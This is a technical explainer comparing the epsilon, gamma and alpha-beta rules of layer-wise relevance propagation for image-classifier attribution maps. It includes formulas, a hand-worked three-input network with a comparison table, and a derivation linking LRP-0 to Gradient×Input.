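# Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: how they differ in attribution maps for image classifiers

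## What a relevance map is and how relevance is passed backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. For an image classifier, it divides the network's score for one class among the pixels of the image. The result is a relevance map, a picture the size of the input in which every pixel holds a signed number, its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance counts as evidence against it. LRP works backward through the network one layer at a time, and at every neuron it splits the relevance that has arrived there according to a rule the analyst chooses. The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules are all in common use, and on the same network and photograph they can produce maps that differ in sign, sharpness and the order of importance among the pixels.

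Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, along with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published in the journal PLOS ONE. They applied the method to neural networks and to an older family of classifiers that count recurring local patterns in an image. Five of the six authors, led by Grégoire Montavon, set out the gamma rule in 2019. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (XAI means explainable AI) that one of the five, Sebastian Lapuschkin, signed the 2015 paper with his birth name, Bach. In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) refer to an earlier technique, published by Landecker and colleagues in 2013, that also passes a score backward without losing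 any of it.

### The parts of a classifier

An image classifier takes in numbers and outputs one score per class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values at each pixel, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. These pass through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation that outputs a single number, called its activation.

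The calculation has three steps. For each neuron i in the layer below, the network multiplies the activation a_i by a weight w_ij that training has set. The product, z_ij = a_i w_ij, is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and it can be positive or negative. Neuron j then adds up its contributions and a constant of its own, the bias b_j. This gives the pre-activation:

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

The last step is an activation function. In most modern image classifiers this is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

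Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 1. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, which with the bias gives a pre-activation of 5, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the second activation rose from 1 to 4, its contribution would be −8, the pre-activation would fall to −1, and the neuron would output zero.

Layers differ mainly in which neurons they connect. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives a contribution from every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives contributions only from a small patch of the layer below, and the network uses the same weights at every position in the image. Convolutional layers usually come first and fully connected ones last. VGG-16, a widely used classifier, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and it performs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image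 (Samek, Arras and colleagues, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*). A network that large has too many weights for anyone to understand its decisions by inspecting them.

The final layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron outputs a logit, the network's raw score for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. LRP normally starts from the logit and ignores the softmax, because each probability depends on all the logits. For example, the probability of "cat" can rise just because the logit of "dog" fell.

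### The backward pass

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, which classifies the image and records every activation. The analyst then picks a class, sets the relevance of its output neuron to that neuron's logit, and sets the relevance of the other output neurons to zero. Most studies use the predicted class, but the method allows any class. Samek, Arras and colleagues note that for a misclassified image, it can be more useful to start from the correct class. Each class gives a different map, so readers need to know which class was chosen to interpret the map.

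From there every neuron hands its relevance down to its inputs. Bach and colleagues describe the process in terms of messages. Neuron j, which holds relevance R_j, sends to each input neuron i a message R_i←j, and the propagation rule fixes the size of that message. A neuron in the lower layer usually feeds many neurons above it and so receives many messages. Its own relevance is their sum:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

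Once every neuron in the lower layer has its total, the same step repeats one layer further down, until the relevance reaches the input. Under the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, a neuron that the ReLU has set to zero receives no relevance, because it contributes nothing to the neurons above it. Many classifiers also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small patch. In these layers, all of a patch's relevance can go to the neuron that supplied the largest activation.

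The input image has three numbers per pixel, one for each color channel, so the backward pass produces three relevances per pixel. The analyst adds them to get one value for each pixel. Positive and negative relevances can cancel in this sum. If a pixel has relevance 2 in the red channel, −2 in the green and 0 in the blue, it appears irrelevant in the map.

### Conservation and the bias share

What makes these numbers shares of the score is a requirement that Bach and colleagues placed at the centre of the method. The messages that a neuron sends out must add up to the relevance it holds:

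Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

This is conservation at a single neuron. Conservation across a whole layer follows from it. The sum of all relevances in the lower layer is the sum of all messages between the two layers, and so is the sum of all relevances in the upper layer; one merely groups the messages by receiver and the other by sender. Repeating the argument down to the pixels gives

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

where f(x) is the logit of the chosen class for image x and p runs over the pixels.

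The practical benefit is that relevances can be added up over regions. Montavon and colleagues show how to pool a pixel-level map into a few larger areas whose totals still sum to the score. An analyst can then see how much of the score falls on an animal and how much on the grass around it.

In a real network the last equation holds only approximately, because a bias adds to the pre-activation but belongs to no input. Suppose a neuron with contributions 6 and −2 and bias 1 holds relevance 5, and a rule splits this in proportion to the terms of the pre-activation. The inputs receive 6 and −2 and the bias receives 1, so only 4 of the 5 units pass back toward the pixels. A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −1, the pre-activation is 3, and a neuron holding relevance 3 would still send 6 and −2 to its inputs, one unit more than it had. These amounts add up over the layers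 to the bias share, which is the part of the class score that a rule assigns to bias terms rather than to pixels.

Researchers handle the bias share in different ways. Bach and colleagues allow spreading a neuron's bias relevance over its inputs, which restores the sum but credits pixels with relevance they did not cause. Anders and colleagues count the bias among the terms that share the relevance, while the version of the alpha-beta rule that Montavon and colleagues print leaves it out, so the bias receives none. Two studies can therefore name the same rule but treat biases differently. Some rules, including the epsilon rule, also lose relevance by design.

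### Reading the colours

To draw a relevance map, the analyst assigns a colour to each relevance value. Usually red marks evidence for the class, blue marks evidence against it, and a neutral colour marks zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which deals with classifiers for microscope images of tissue, follows this convention on a scale from −1 to 1. One figure in the 2015 paper instead uses green for zero, yellow and red for values above it, and blue for values below it. Zennit, the LRP software that Anders and colleagues describe, offers a palette with black at zero. It stores a map's intensities separately from the palette, so a user can recolour a finished map without computing the relevances again.

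The scale affects how a relevance map looks more than the palette does. Bach and colleagues divide each relevance by the largest absolute relevance in the same map, which gives the strongest pixel full colour however small its relevance was. A map for a class with a tiny logit can then look as vivid as one for a class with a large logit. They caution that when the image contains none of the classes, this scaling may highlight what would otherwise look like noise. Alternatively, they suggest dividing by the maximum over a whole set of images, which preserves the relative sizes of relevances across the set.

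Some relevance maps are displayed without the sign of the relevance. When Samek, Arras and colleagues overlay a map on the original image, they first take the absolute value at each pixel and blur the result. This is a reasonable way to show where relevance is concentrated, but it makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it.

Red can also appear outside the object. Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and coded blank pixels as −1 instead of 0, so that blank paper could contribute to the score. In an image of a "4" with an open top, the gap at the top received positive relevance when they explained the class "4". It counted as negative evidence when they explained the class "9", because a "9" would have a stroke there. The gap is a sensible way to tell the two digits apart, though a reader who expects a map to trace the object's outline would think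 it was a fault to highlight it.

### Shares of a score and responses to a change

A pixel's relevance is its share of the classifier's score, which is different from how much the score would change if the pixel changed. For example, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. A pixel with value 0 and weight 5 contributes nothing to the score, so its relevance is 0, but raising its value by 1 would raise the score by 5.

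Sensitivity analysis, an older way of making such maps, takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and typically squares it. Montavon and colleagues point out that these squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, so the method divides up the function's local slope rather than its value. For a handwritten digit, it shows which pixels, if changed, would make the image more or less like its class, but not what made the image a member of that class.

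*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares sensitivity analysis with LRP on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis strongly marks parts of the empty street, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. The LRP map puts its relevance on the visible parts of the scooter.

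Both kinds of map are valid, but they measure different things. A pixel's relevance is its share of the score. In a linear classifier, this share is exactly how much the score drops when the pixel is set to zero. In a deep network, neurons switch on and off as the image changes, so removing a pixel with relevance 2 may lower the score by more than 2, or by much less. Conservation does not guarantee that removing the pixels with high relevance lowers the score most, so this has to be tested by experiment.

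### What conservation leaves open

Conservation fixes the total relevance but leaves its division among the inputs largely open. If the example neuron has zero bias, its contributions of 6 and −2 give a pre-activation of 4. Suppose its relevance is also 4. One split sends 6 to the first input and −2 to the second. Another divides the 4 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, sending 3 to the first input and 1 to the second. Both splits add up to 4, but the second input counts as evidence against the class under the first split and as evidence for it under the other.

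Bach and colleagues use a split of the second kind, for a linear classifier, as a cautionary example. It satisfies conservation but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the score, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems. They mention that an analyst could also require the larger of two positive contributions to receive at least as much relevance as the smaller when a neuron's relevance and the sum of its contributions are both positive. This excludes some absurd splits but still does not determine the amounts. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can meet, and leave the choice among them "to the appreciation of the user".

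Later work by members of the same group has not settled which way of splitting relevance is correct. Samek, Montavon and colleagues write that a good decomposition needs other criteria besides conservation, such as the ratio of positive to negative relevance, and that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. Samek, Arras and colleagues add that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether a split is correct.

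An analyst can apply two permitted rules to the same network, photograph and logit and find that a patch of background is blue in one map and red in the other. What, if anything, can a study then conclude about whether that patch counted for or against the class?

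## The rules written out and applied to one small network

The rules treat negative contributions differently, which is the main reason a patch of background can be blue in one map and red or blank in another. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule give negative contributions the same weight as positive ones, while the gamma rule gives them less. The alpha-beta rule fixes in advance how much relevance they receive in total, and in its α1β0 setting that total is zero.

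The formulas are easy to compare on the neuron from the end of the last section, which has contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 4. Here z_ij⁺ means max(z_ij, 0) and z_ij⁻ means min(z_ij, 0), so they pick out the positive and negative contributions.

### LRP-0

LRP-0 splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

This split gave the example neuron's inputs relevances of 6 and −2. If every layer of a ReLU network uses LRP-0, the resulting map is the same as that of Gradient×Input, which multiplies each pixel value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel.

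In deep networks these maps look noisy, and researchers disagree about the cause. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, attribute the noise to the division by z_j. When positive and negative contributions almost cancel, z_j is close to zero and the messages become huge. For example, a neuron with contributions of 6 and −5.9 and a relevance of 1 sends out 60 and −59. They trained a network of three fully connected layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but they found that the pixels LRP-0 ranked highest were a poor guide to the digit.

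Samek and colleagues instead attribute the noise to the gradient, which in a deep network changes erratically between nearly identical inputs. LRP-0's equality with Gradient×Input supports their explanation, because Gradient×Input involves no division, so small denominators can't cause its noise. Under LRP-0, a ReLU neuron with a tiny pre-activation also has a tiny activation, and its relevance shrinks in proportion, so the small numbers cancel. Because they see the deep network's gradient as the problem, Samek and colleagues would keep LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the last few layers of a classifier.

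### The epsilon rule

The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The sign factor is +1 when the pre-activation is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, so ε always moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 1, the example neuron divides by 5 instead of 4. It passes back relevance values of 4.8 and −1.6, which add up to 3.2, and the remaining 0.8 is lost.

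Bach and colleagues work out how much relevance gets through. For a positive pre-activation, the messages add up to

R_j · (1 − (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε))

so the bias and ε both take a share, and a very large ε absorbs everything. Without a bias, the fraction that survives is z_j / (z_j + ε). When ε = 1, a neuron with a pre-activation of 9 loses a tenth of its relevance, while one with a pre-activation of 0.1 loses about 91%.

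The epsilon rule shrinks all the messages from one neuron by the same factor, so their signs and proportions stay as they were under LRP-0. The map can still change shape because a pixel collects relevance through many neurons, and the messages from some neurons shrink much more than those from others. According to Samek and colleagues, the purpose of the rule is to suppress neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory, which leaves a sparser map.

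Some versions of the formula leave out the sign factor, including those in Nyiri and Gibaru and in Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*. The omission makes no difference at an active ReLU neuron, since its pre-activation is positive, but it matters at an output neuron with a negative logit. If the logit is −1 and ε is 1, the version without the sign factor divides by zero.

The effect of a given ε depends on how large the pre-activations are. Anders and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical choice, and the tissue study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1. Montavon's (2016) *Tutorial*, a coding guide last updated in 2019, instead sets ε for VGG-16 to a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations, so ε scales with them. Two studies can both report using the epsilon rule even if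 ε absorbs almost none of the score in one and most of it in the other.

### The gamma rule

The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones alone:

R_i←j = (z_ij + γ · max(z_ij, 0)) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ · max(z_kj, 0)) · R_j

The sum runs over all inputs k of neuron j and may include the bias. With γ = 1, the example neuron's contributions become 12 and −2, which add up to 10. Its messages are then 4.8 and −0.8, which still total 4, but the negative message is much smaller in magnitude than the −2 of LRP-0. The rule reduces to LRP-0 when γ is zero and approaches α1β0 as γ goes to infinity.

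Samek and colleagues recommend favouring positive contributions in convolutional layers. They argue that it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel helped or hurt when many such layers are stacked, and that assigning relevance to groups of pixels is more practical. LRP-0 might give two neighbouring pixels relevances of 60 and −59, while the gamma rule would give them values much smaller in magnitude.

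*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) uses the rule in terms of contributions, as above. Samek and colleagues, Anders and colleagues, and Nyiri and Gibaru write it in terms of weights, with a_i · (w_ij + γ · max(w_ij, 0)) in the numerator. The two forms agree when no activation is negative, because each contribution has the same sign as its weight.

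The weight and contribution forms of the γ rule give different results when an activation is negative. Suppose the activation is −1 and γ = 1. If the weight is 3, the contribution is −3, and the weight form doubles it to −6, even though the rule is meant to amplify positive contributions. If the weight is −3, the contribution is 3, and the weight form leaves it unchanged. The contribution form correctly leaves the −3 unchanged and doubles the 3 to 6.

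The difference arises at the pixels but not between ReLU layers, which never output negative numbers. Before an image enters VGG-16, Montavon's code subtracts an average colour and divides by a standard deviation, so a black pixel has a value of about −2.1 in the red channel. Some newer networks also replace the ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function that can output small negative values.

Binder and colleagues point out another problem with a small γ: negative contributions may bring the denominator close to zero. Take an output neuron with contributions of 2 and −3, giving a logit of −1. With γ = 0.5, the contributions become 3 and −3, and the denominator is zero. With γ = 1, they become 4 and −3, the denominator is 1, and the inputs receive relevances of −4 and 3. LRP-0 would assign them 2 and −3, so the gamma rule reverses both signs. Neither problem can occur at an active ReLU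 neuron, because the pre-activation is already positive and γ only adds to it. An analyst explaining a class with a negative logit needs to check for both.

### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule splits the positive and the negative contributions separately and then combines the results:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j, with β ≥ 0 and α − β = 1

Each fraction sums to one across the inputs. The positive contributions therefore receive α times the neuron's relevance in total and the negative ones receive −β times the neuron's relevance, which conserves the total. Bach and colleagues put the positive part of the bias in the first denominator and the negative part in the second.

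Most studies use one of two settings. In α2β1, the example neuron sends 2 × 4 = 8 to the input with the positive contribution and −4 to the other. In α1β0, also called the z-plus rule, it sends 4 and 0.

These amounts don't depend on how large the negative contributions are compared with the positive ones. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 100 and −1 and a relevance of 99. LRP-0 sends 100 and −1, while α2β1 sends 198 and −99. Under α2β1, the input that lowered the activation by only 1 therefore gets half as much relevance, in absolute value, as the input that raised it by 100. For the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2, LRP-0 matches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5. In effect, β varies from neuron to neuron under LRP-0, depending on the contributions, while the alpha-beta rule uses the same β for every neuron.

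If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the formula is zero divided by zero. Treating it as zero would make the neuron pass on twice its relevance under α2β1, so the software must handle this case separately.

In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) describe β as controlling how much inhibition enters the map, and observe that β = 1 gives sharper maps. Samek and colleagues suggest α1β0 in every hidden layer as a first attempt on an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to tune, but add that its maps tend to be too unselective on ordinary image classifiers. If relevance starts from a positive logit and every layer uses α1β0, the map has no negative relevance, and therefore no blue, whatever the image contains.

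### How papers write β

The sign of β varies between papers. Bach and colleagues add the two terms instead of subtracting the second, and require α + β = 1. In their notation, α2β1 has α = 2 and β = −1, and Nyiri and Gibaru still used this notation in 2025. Binder and colleagues, in their 2016 and 2025 papers, drop α and multiply the positive term by 1 + β and the negative term by −β, so "β = 1" means α2β1 and "β = 0" means α1β0.

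Anders and colleagues mix the notations in their appendix. Their formula subtracts the β term, but the text gives the condition as α + β = 1 and lists α = 2, β = −1 as a common choice. With those values, the formula would make the example neuron send out 8 and 4, three times the relevance it holds, and the negative contribution would count in favour of the class. Tripling the total at each of ten layers would multiply it by 59,049. The mistake would show in the sum over the pixels, but it might not show in the picture if the analyst scales the colours to the map's own maximum.

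The notation that adds the terms also allows settings that the constraint β ≥ 0 rules out in the notation that subtracts them. Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2 to illustrate conservation. With these values, the example neuron passes a relevance of 2 to each input, including the one that lowered its activation.

### Two meanings of "gamma plus epsilon"

An analyst can put γ and ε into the same formula. The gamma-plus-epsilon rule is

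R_i←j = (z_ij + γ · max(z_ij, 0)) / (ε + Σ_k (z_kj + γ · max(z_kj, 0))) · R_j

for a neuron with a positive denominator. With both constants at 1, the example neuron divides 12 and −2 by 11 and sends out 4.36 and −0.73. The missing amount is 0.36, less than half of the 0.8 that the epsilon rule absorbed with the same ε. The gamma term has raised the rest of the denominator from 4 to 10, and ε matters less beside a larger number.

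Montavon's tutorial gives a general formula of this kind, with LRP-0, epsilon and gamma as special cases, and computes it in four steps:

1. Run the layer forward with the modified weights, and add ε to get the denominators.
2. Divide each upper neuron's relevance by its denominator.
3. Send the quotients back through the modified weights, adding them up at each lower neuron.
4. Multiply each of these sums by the lower neuron's activation.

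However, the tutorial's code for VGG-16 never uses both constants in the same layer, apart from a safeguard of one billionth against division by zero. It assigns different rules to different layers, which is called a composite. "Gamma plus epsilon" can also refer to this arrangement, which produces different maps from using both constants in one layer.

Even composites that combine gamma and epsilon can apply different rules to the same layers. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Montavon's code uses the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in the second to seventh convolutional layers, the epsilon rule in the last six and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. EpsilonGammaBox, a ready-made composite in the software Zennit that Anders and colleagues describe, uses gamma in all the convolutional layers after the first, including the last six, and epsilon in the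 fully connected ones.

Montavon runs this composite on a photograph of a castle, for which the "castle" logit is 11.0. The resulting map shows the outline of the castle in red, and a traffic sign and a roof on the left in blue. Because the composite applies four different rules, no single rule accounts for the blue on the traffic sign.

Anders and colleagues report that early studies used one rule throughout the network and got poor explanations, and that composites have since become standard practice. Not all composites include gamma; the tissue study uses epsilon in the fully connected layer and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones. If the task has an objective measure of explanation quality, Samek and colleagues suggest trying various combinations and keeping the one that scores best. That is sensible, but that score is then not independent evidence that the map is right.

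A composite also involves choices about other layers. Montavon's code treats max-pooling layers as if they averaged their inputs, so every neuron in a patch can receive some relevance, not only the one with the largest activation. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Samek and colleagues merge these into the neighbouring layer before the backward pass, without changing the network's output.

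### Rules for the pixel layer

The layer that reads the pixels usually gets a rule of its own, because pixel values can be negative and a value of zero has no special meaning. The box rule uses the lowest value l_i and the highest value h_i that a pixel can take:

R_i←j = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻) · R_j

The numerator equals (x_i − l_i) · w_ij for a positive weight and (x_i − h_i) · w_ij for a negative weight, and neither can be negative. Each neuron in the first layer therefore gives all its pixels relevance of the same sign, so the mixture of red and blue in the map comes from the layers above.

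Two simpler rules ignore the pixel values. The w² rule splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and the flat rule gives every input of a neuron an equal share. Samek and colleagues recommend the flat rule when the aim is only to show which region a neuron responds to, not which features inside it mattered.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show how far the rules can diverge. It has no biases, so the bias share is zero. The inputs are x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and x3 = 1, and the network computes

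h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + x3) = ReLU(2 − 2 + 1) = 1

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) = ReLU(1 + 2 − 1) = 2

output = 3h1 − h2 = 3 − 2 = 1

The contributions to h1 are 2, −2 and 1, and those to h2 are 1, 2 and −1. The output receives 3 from h1 and −2 from h2. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 at the output.

**LRP-0.** The rule divides the contributions to the output, 3 and −2, by the output's pre-activation of 1, which gives h1 a relevance of 3 and h2 a relevance of −2. It then multiplies the inputs' contributions to h1 by 3/1, giving 6, −6 and 3, and their contributions to h2 by −2/2, giving −1, −2 and 1. Adding the two values for each input gives relevances of (5, −8, 4).

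The messages from h2 have the opposite sign to the inputs' contributions because h2 lowers the output. On this path, x2 counts against the class because it raises h2, and x3 counts in favour because it lowers h2.

Under the **epsilon rule with ε = 1**, the denominator at the output is 2, so h1 receives 1.5 and h2 receives −1. At h1 the denominator is also 2, and the messages to the inputs are 1.5, −1.5 and 0.75. At h2 it is 3, and the messages are −0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. The map is (1.17, −2.17, 1.08), which adds up to 0.08.

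The relevances sum to only 8% of the score because h1 loses half of its positive relevance and h2 loses only a third of its negative relevance, so the remaining amounts nearly cancel. This does not mean that the map explains only 8% of the score, since the individual relevances are still larger in magnitude than the score. With ε = 0.01, the map is (4.90, −7.85, 3.93) and the sum is 0.97.

**The gamma rule with γ = 1** changes the contributions to the output to 6 and −2, so h1 gets a relevance of 6/4 = 1.5 and h2 gets −0.5. The contributions to h1 become 4, −2 and 2, which sum to 4, so its messages to the inputs are 1.5, −0.75 and 0.75. The contributions to h2 become 2, 4 and −1, which sum to 5, so its messages are −0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. Adding the messages at each input gives the map (1.30, −1.15, 0.85). With γ = 0.25, which Montavon uses for VGG-16, the map would be (2.54, −3.49, 1.95).

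Under the **gamma-plus-epsilon rule**, with gamma and epsilon both set to 1, each of the gamma rule's denominators grows by 1. The output passes 6/5 = 1.2 to h1 and −0.4 to h2. Then h1 passes 0.96, −0.48 and 0.48 to the three inputs, and h2 passes −0.13, −0.27 and 0.07. The resulting map is (0.83, −0.75, 0.55), which sums to 0.63.

**A composite of epsilon and gamma.** Suppose the output layer uses the epsilon rule and the layer below uses the gamma rule, again with both constants at 1. The hidden neurons receive relevance of 1.5 and −1, as under epsilon, and the gamma rule distributes these amounts to the inputs. The resulting map is (1.10, −1.55, 0.95), in which x2 receives about twice as much negative relevance as when both constants act in every layer.

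**α2β1.** The output has one positive and one negative contribution, so h1 gets 2 and h2 gets −1. At h1, x1 and x3 contribute positively and share 2 × 2 = 4 in the ratio 2 to 1, while x2 gets −1 × 2 = −2. The messages from h1 are therefore 2.67, −2 and 1.33. At h2, x1 and x2 contribute positively and share 2 × (−1) = −2 in the ratio 1 to 2, while x3 gets −1 × (−1) = 1. Adding the messages to each input gives the map (2.00, −3.33, 2.33).

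The **α1β0** rule assigns all the relevance to h1, because h2's contribution to the output is negative. It then splits h1's relevance of 1 between x1 and x3 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives the map (0.67, 0, 0.33).

| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 5.00 | −8.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 1.50 | −1.00 | 1.17 | −2.17 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
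| Gamma (γ = 1) | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.30 | −1.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gamma-plus-epsilon (both 1) | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.83 | −0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Composite (epsilon above, gamma below) | 1.50 | −1.00 | 1.10 | −1.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| α2β1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| α1β0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| *Fall in output when set to zero* | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 | −8.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 |

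The relevance of x2 varies most from rule to rule. It is the largest in absolute value under LRP-0, epsilon, the composite and α2β1, slightly smaller than that of x1 under gamma and gamma-plus-epsilon, and zero under α1β0. The input x2 lowers h1 and raises h2, and both effects count against the class. The α1β0 rule omits the first because x2's contribution to h1 is negative, and the second because h2 has no relevance to pass on.

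The top positive input also changes, from x1 under every other rule to x3 under α2β1. Because x3 is the only input that lowers h2, α2β1 gives it one unit of relevance through h2, while x1 loses 0.67. LRP-0 also gives x3 one unit through h2, but that matters less because x1 receives 6 from h1 and x3 receives 3.

### Setting each input to zero

Setting each input to zero in turn shows its effect on the output. With x1 at zero, h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, so the output falls from 1 to −1. With x2 at zero, h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so the output rises to 9. With x3 at zero, h1 is 0 and h2 is 3, so the output falls to −3. Subtracting each new output from the original gives 2 for x1, −8 for x2 and 4 for x3.

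No rule reproduces all three effects, and no rule that conserves relevance could, because the effects add up to −2 and the relevances must add up to the output, 1. The effects of removing inputs one at a time don't have to add up to the output, because each input's effect depends on which others are present.

LRP-0 gives x2 and x3 the correct relevance but gives x1 a relevance of 5, although removing x1 lowers the output by only 2. The ReLU causes this error. Without x1, the pre-activation of h1 drops from 1 to −1, but its activation stops at 0, so it falls by one unit instead of two. Since the output multiplies h1 by 3, the output falls by 3 less than the 5 that LRP-0 assigns. Removing x2 or x3 does not push any pre-activation below zero, so the ReLU cuts nothing off.

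The most misleading entry is the zero relevance that α1β0 assigns to x2, because removing x2 changes the output more than removing either of the other inputs. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network ignored x2. All the other rules at least give x2 the correct sign.

It is a coincidence that α2β1 matches the effect of x1 exactly on this input and is the only rule to rank x3 above x1, as the removals do. If x1 is 2 instead of 1, the output is 6 and α2β1 gives x1 a relevance of 13.2, though setting x1 to zero lowers the output by only 7. The rule also now ranks x1 above x3.

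## What is proved about the epsilon rule

As ε goes to zero, the epsilon rule becomes LRP-0, which produces the same map as Gradient×Input on a network made of ReLU and max-pooling layers. The known properties of an image classifier's gradient, including its faults, therefore apply to these maps too.

### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

The proof writes each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_j = a_j c_j, and follows the factor down through the network. At the output neuron, the relevance is the logit itself, so the factor is 1. One layer down, LRP-0 gives neuron i

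R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j c_j

Every term contains a_i, so the factor for neuron i is

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j

An active ReLU neuron has an activation equal to its pre-activation, so a_j / z_j is 1. An inactive one has an activation of zero, so the ratio is 0. The derivative of the ReLU takes the same two values in the same two cases. The equation is therefore the chain rule, and since c starts at 1, as the derivative of the logit with respect to itself does, c_i is the derivative of the logit with respect to a_i in every layer. At the pixels this gives

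R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The same argument applies to max-pooling. The neuron with the largest activation in a patch passes that activation on unchanged and receives all the relevance, so its factor stays the same. This matches the gradient, because the derivative of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others.

In the small network worked by hand earlier, both hidden neurons are active, so near that input the output equals

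3(2x1 − x2 + x3) − (x1 + x2 − x3) = 5x1 − 4x2 + 4x3

The gradient is (5, −4, 4). Multiplying it by the inputs (1, 2, 1) gives (5, −8, 4), which is the LRP-0 map.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early version of this proof, which requires that the denominator z_j include the bias and that relevance start from the value before any final sigmoid or softmax. Montavon's tutorial code would not reproduce Gradient×Input even with LRP-0 in every other layer, because its max-pooling step spreads relevance over the whole patch.

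*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) repeats the derivation for linear layers and concludes that computing the map through the gradient needs no ε to stabilise it, because it involves no division. Anders and colleagues report that software packages often offer LRP-0 or the epsilon rule as their only version of LRP, even though the literature does not recommend either for every network. Many analysts who used such a package and report only that they applied "LRP" may therefore have produced Gradient×Input maps, or maps close to them, without knowing it.

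### Other activation functions

The derivation uses the ReLU only in its last step. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) leave the ratio f(z)/z unsimplified, so their result holds for any activation function f. When ε is small enough to neglect, the epsilon rule multiplies the input by a modified gradient in which f(z)/z replaces f′(z) at every neuron.

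The derivative is the slope of the activation curve at the neuron's current input z, and the ratio f(z)/z is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. The two are equal for the ReLU but can differ widely for tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At z = 2, the derivative of tanh is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. Gradient×Input passes back very little through such a neuron because a small change in its input hardly affects its output, while the epsilon rule passes back about half of what it would through a ReLU.

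The sigmoid function causes more serious trouble because it outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. At z = 0.01 its derivative is 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. On handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0). The relevance was concentrated on a few pixels. They suspect that the exploding ratio is the cause, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If f(0) = 0, as with ReLU and tanh, the ratio stays bounded near zero even without ε.

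For activation functions of that kind, and in networks without biases, they also prove that the epsilon rule matches DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference image. DeepLIFT explains the difference between an image's score and the reference image's score.

### What a positive ε changes

Ancona and colleagues omit ε from their proof, but it is easy to restore. With ε included, each neuron passes on a fraction |z| / (|z| + ε) of the relevance it would pass on under LRP-0. The epsilon map is therefore the input times a gradient in which every active ReLU has a slope below 1, with the lowest slopes for the neurons with the smallest pre-activations.

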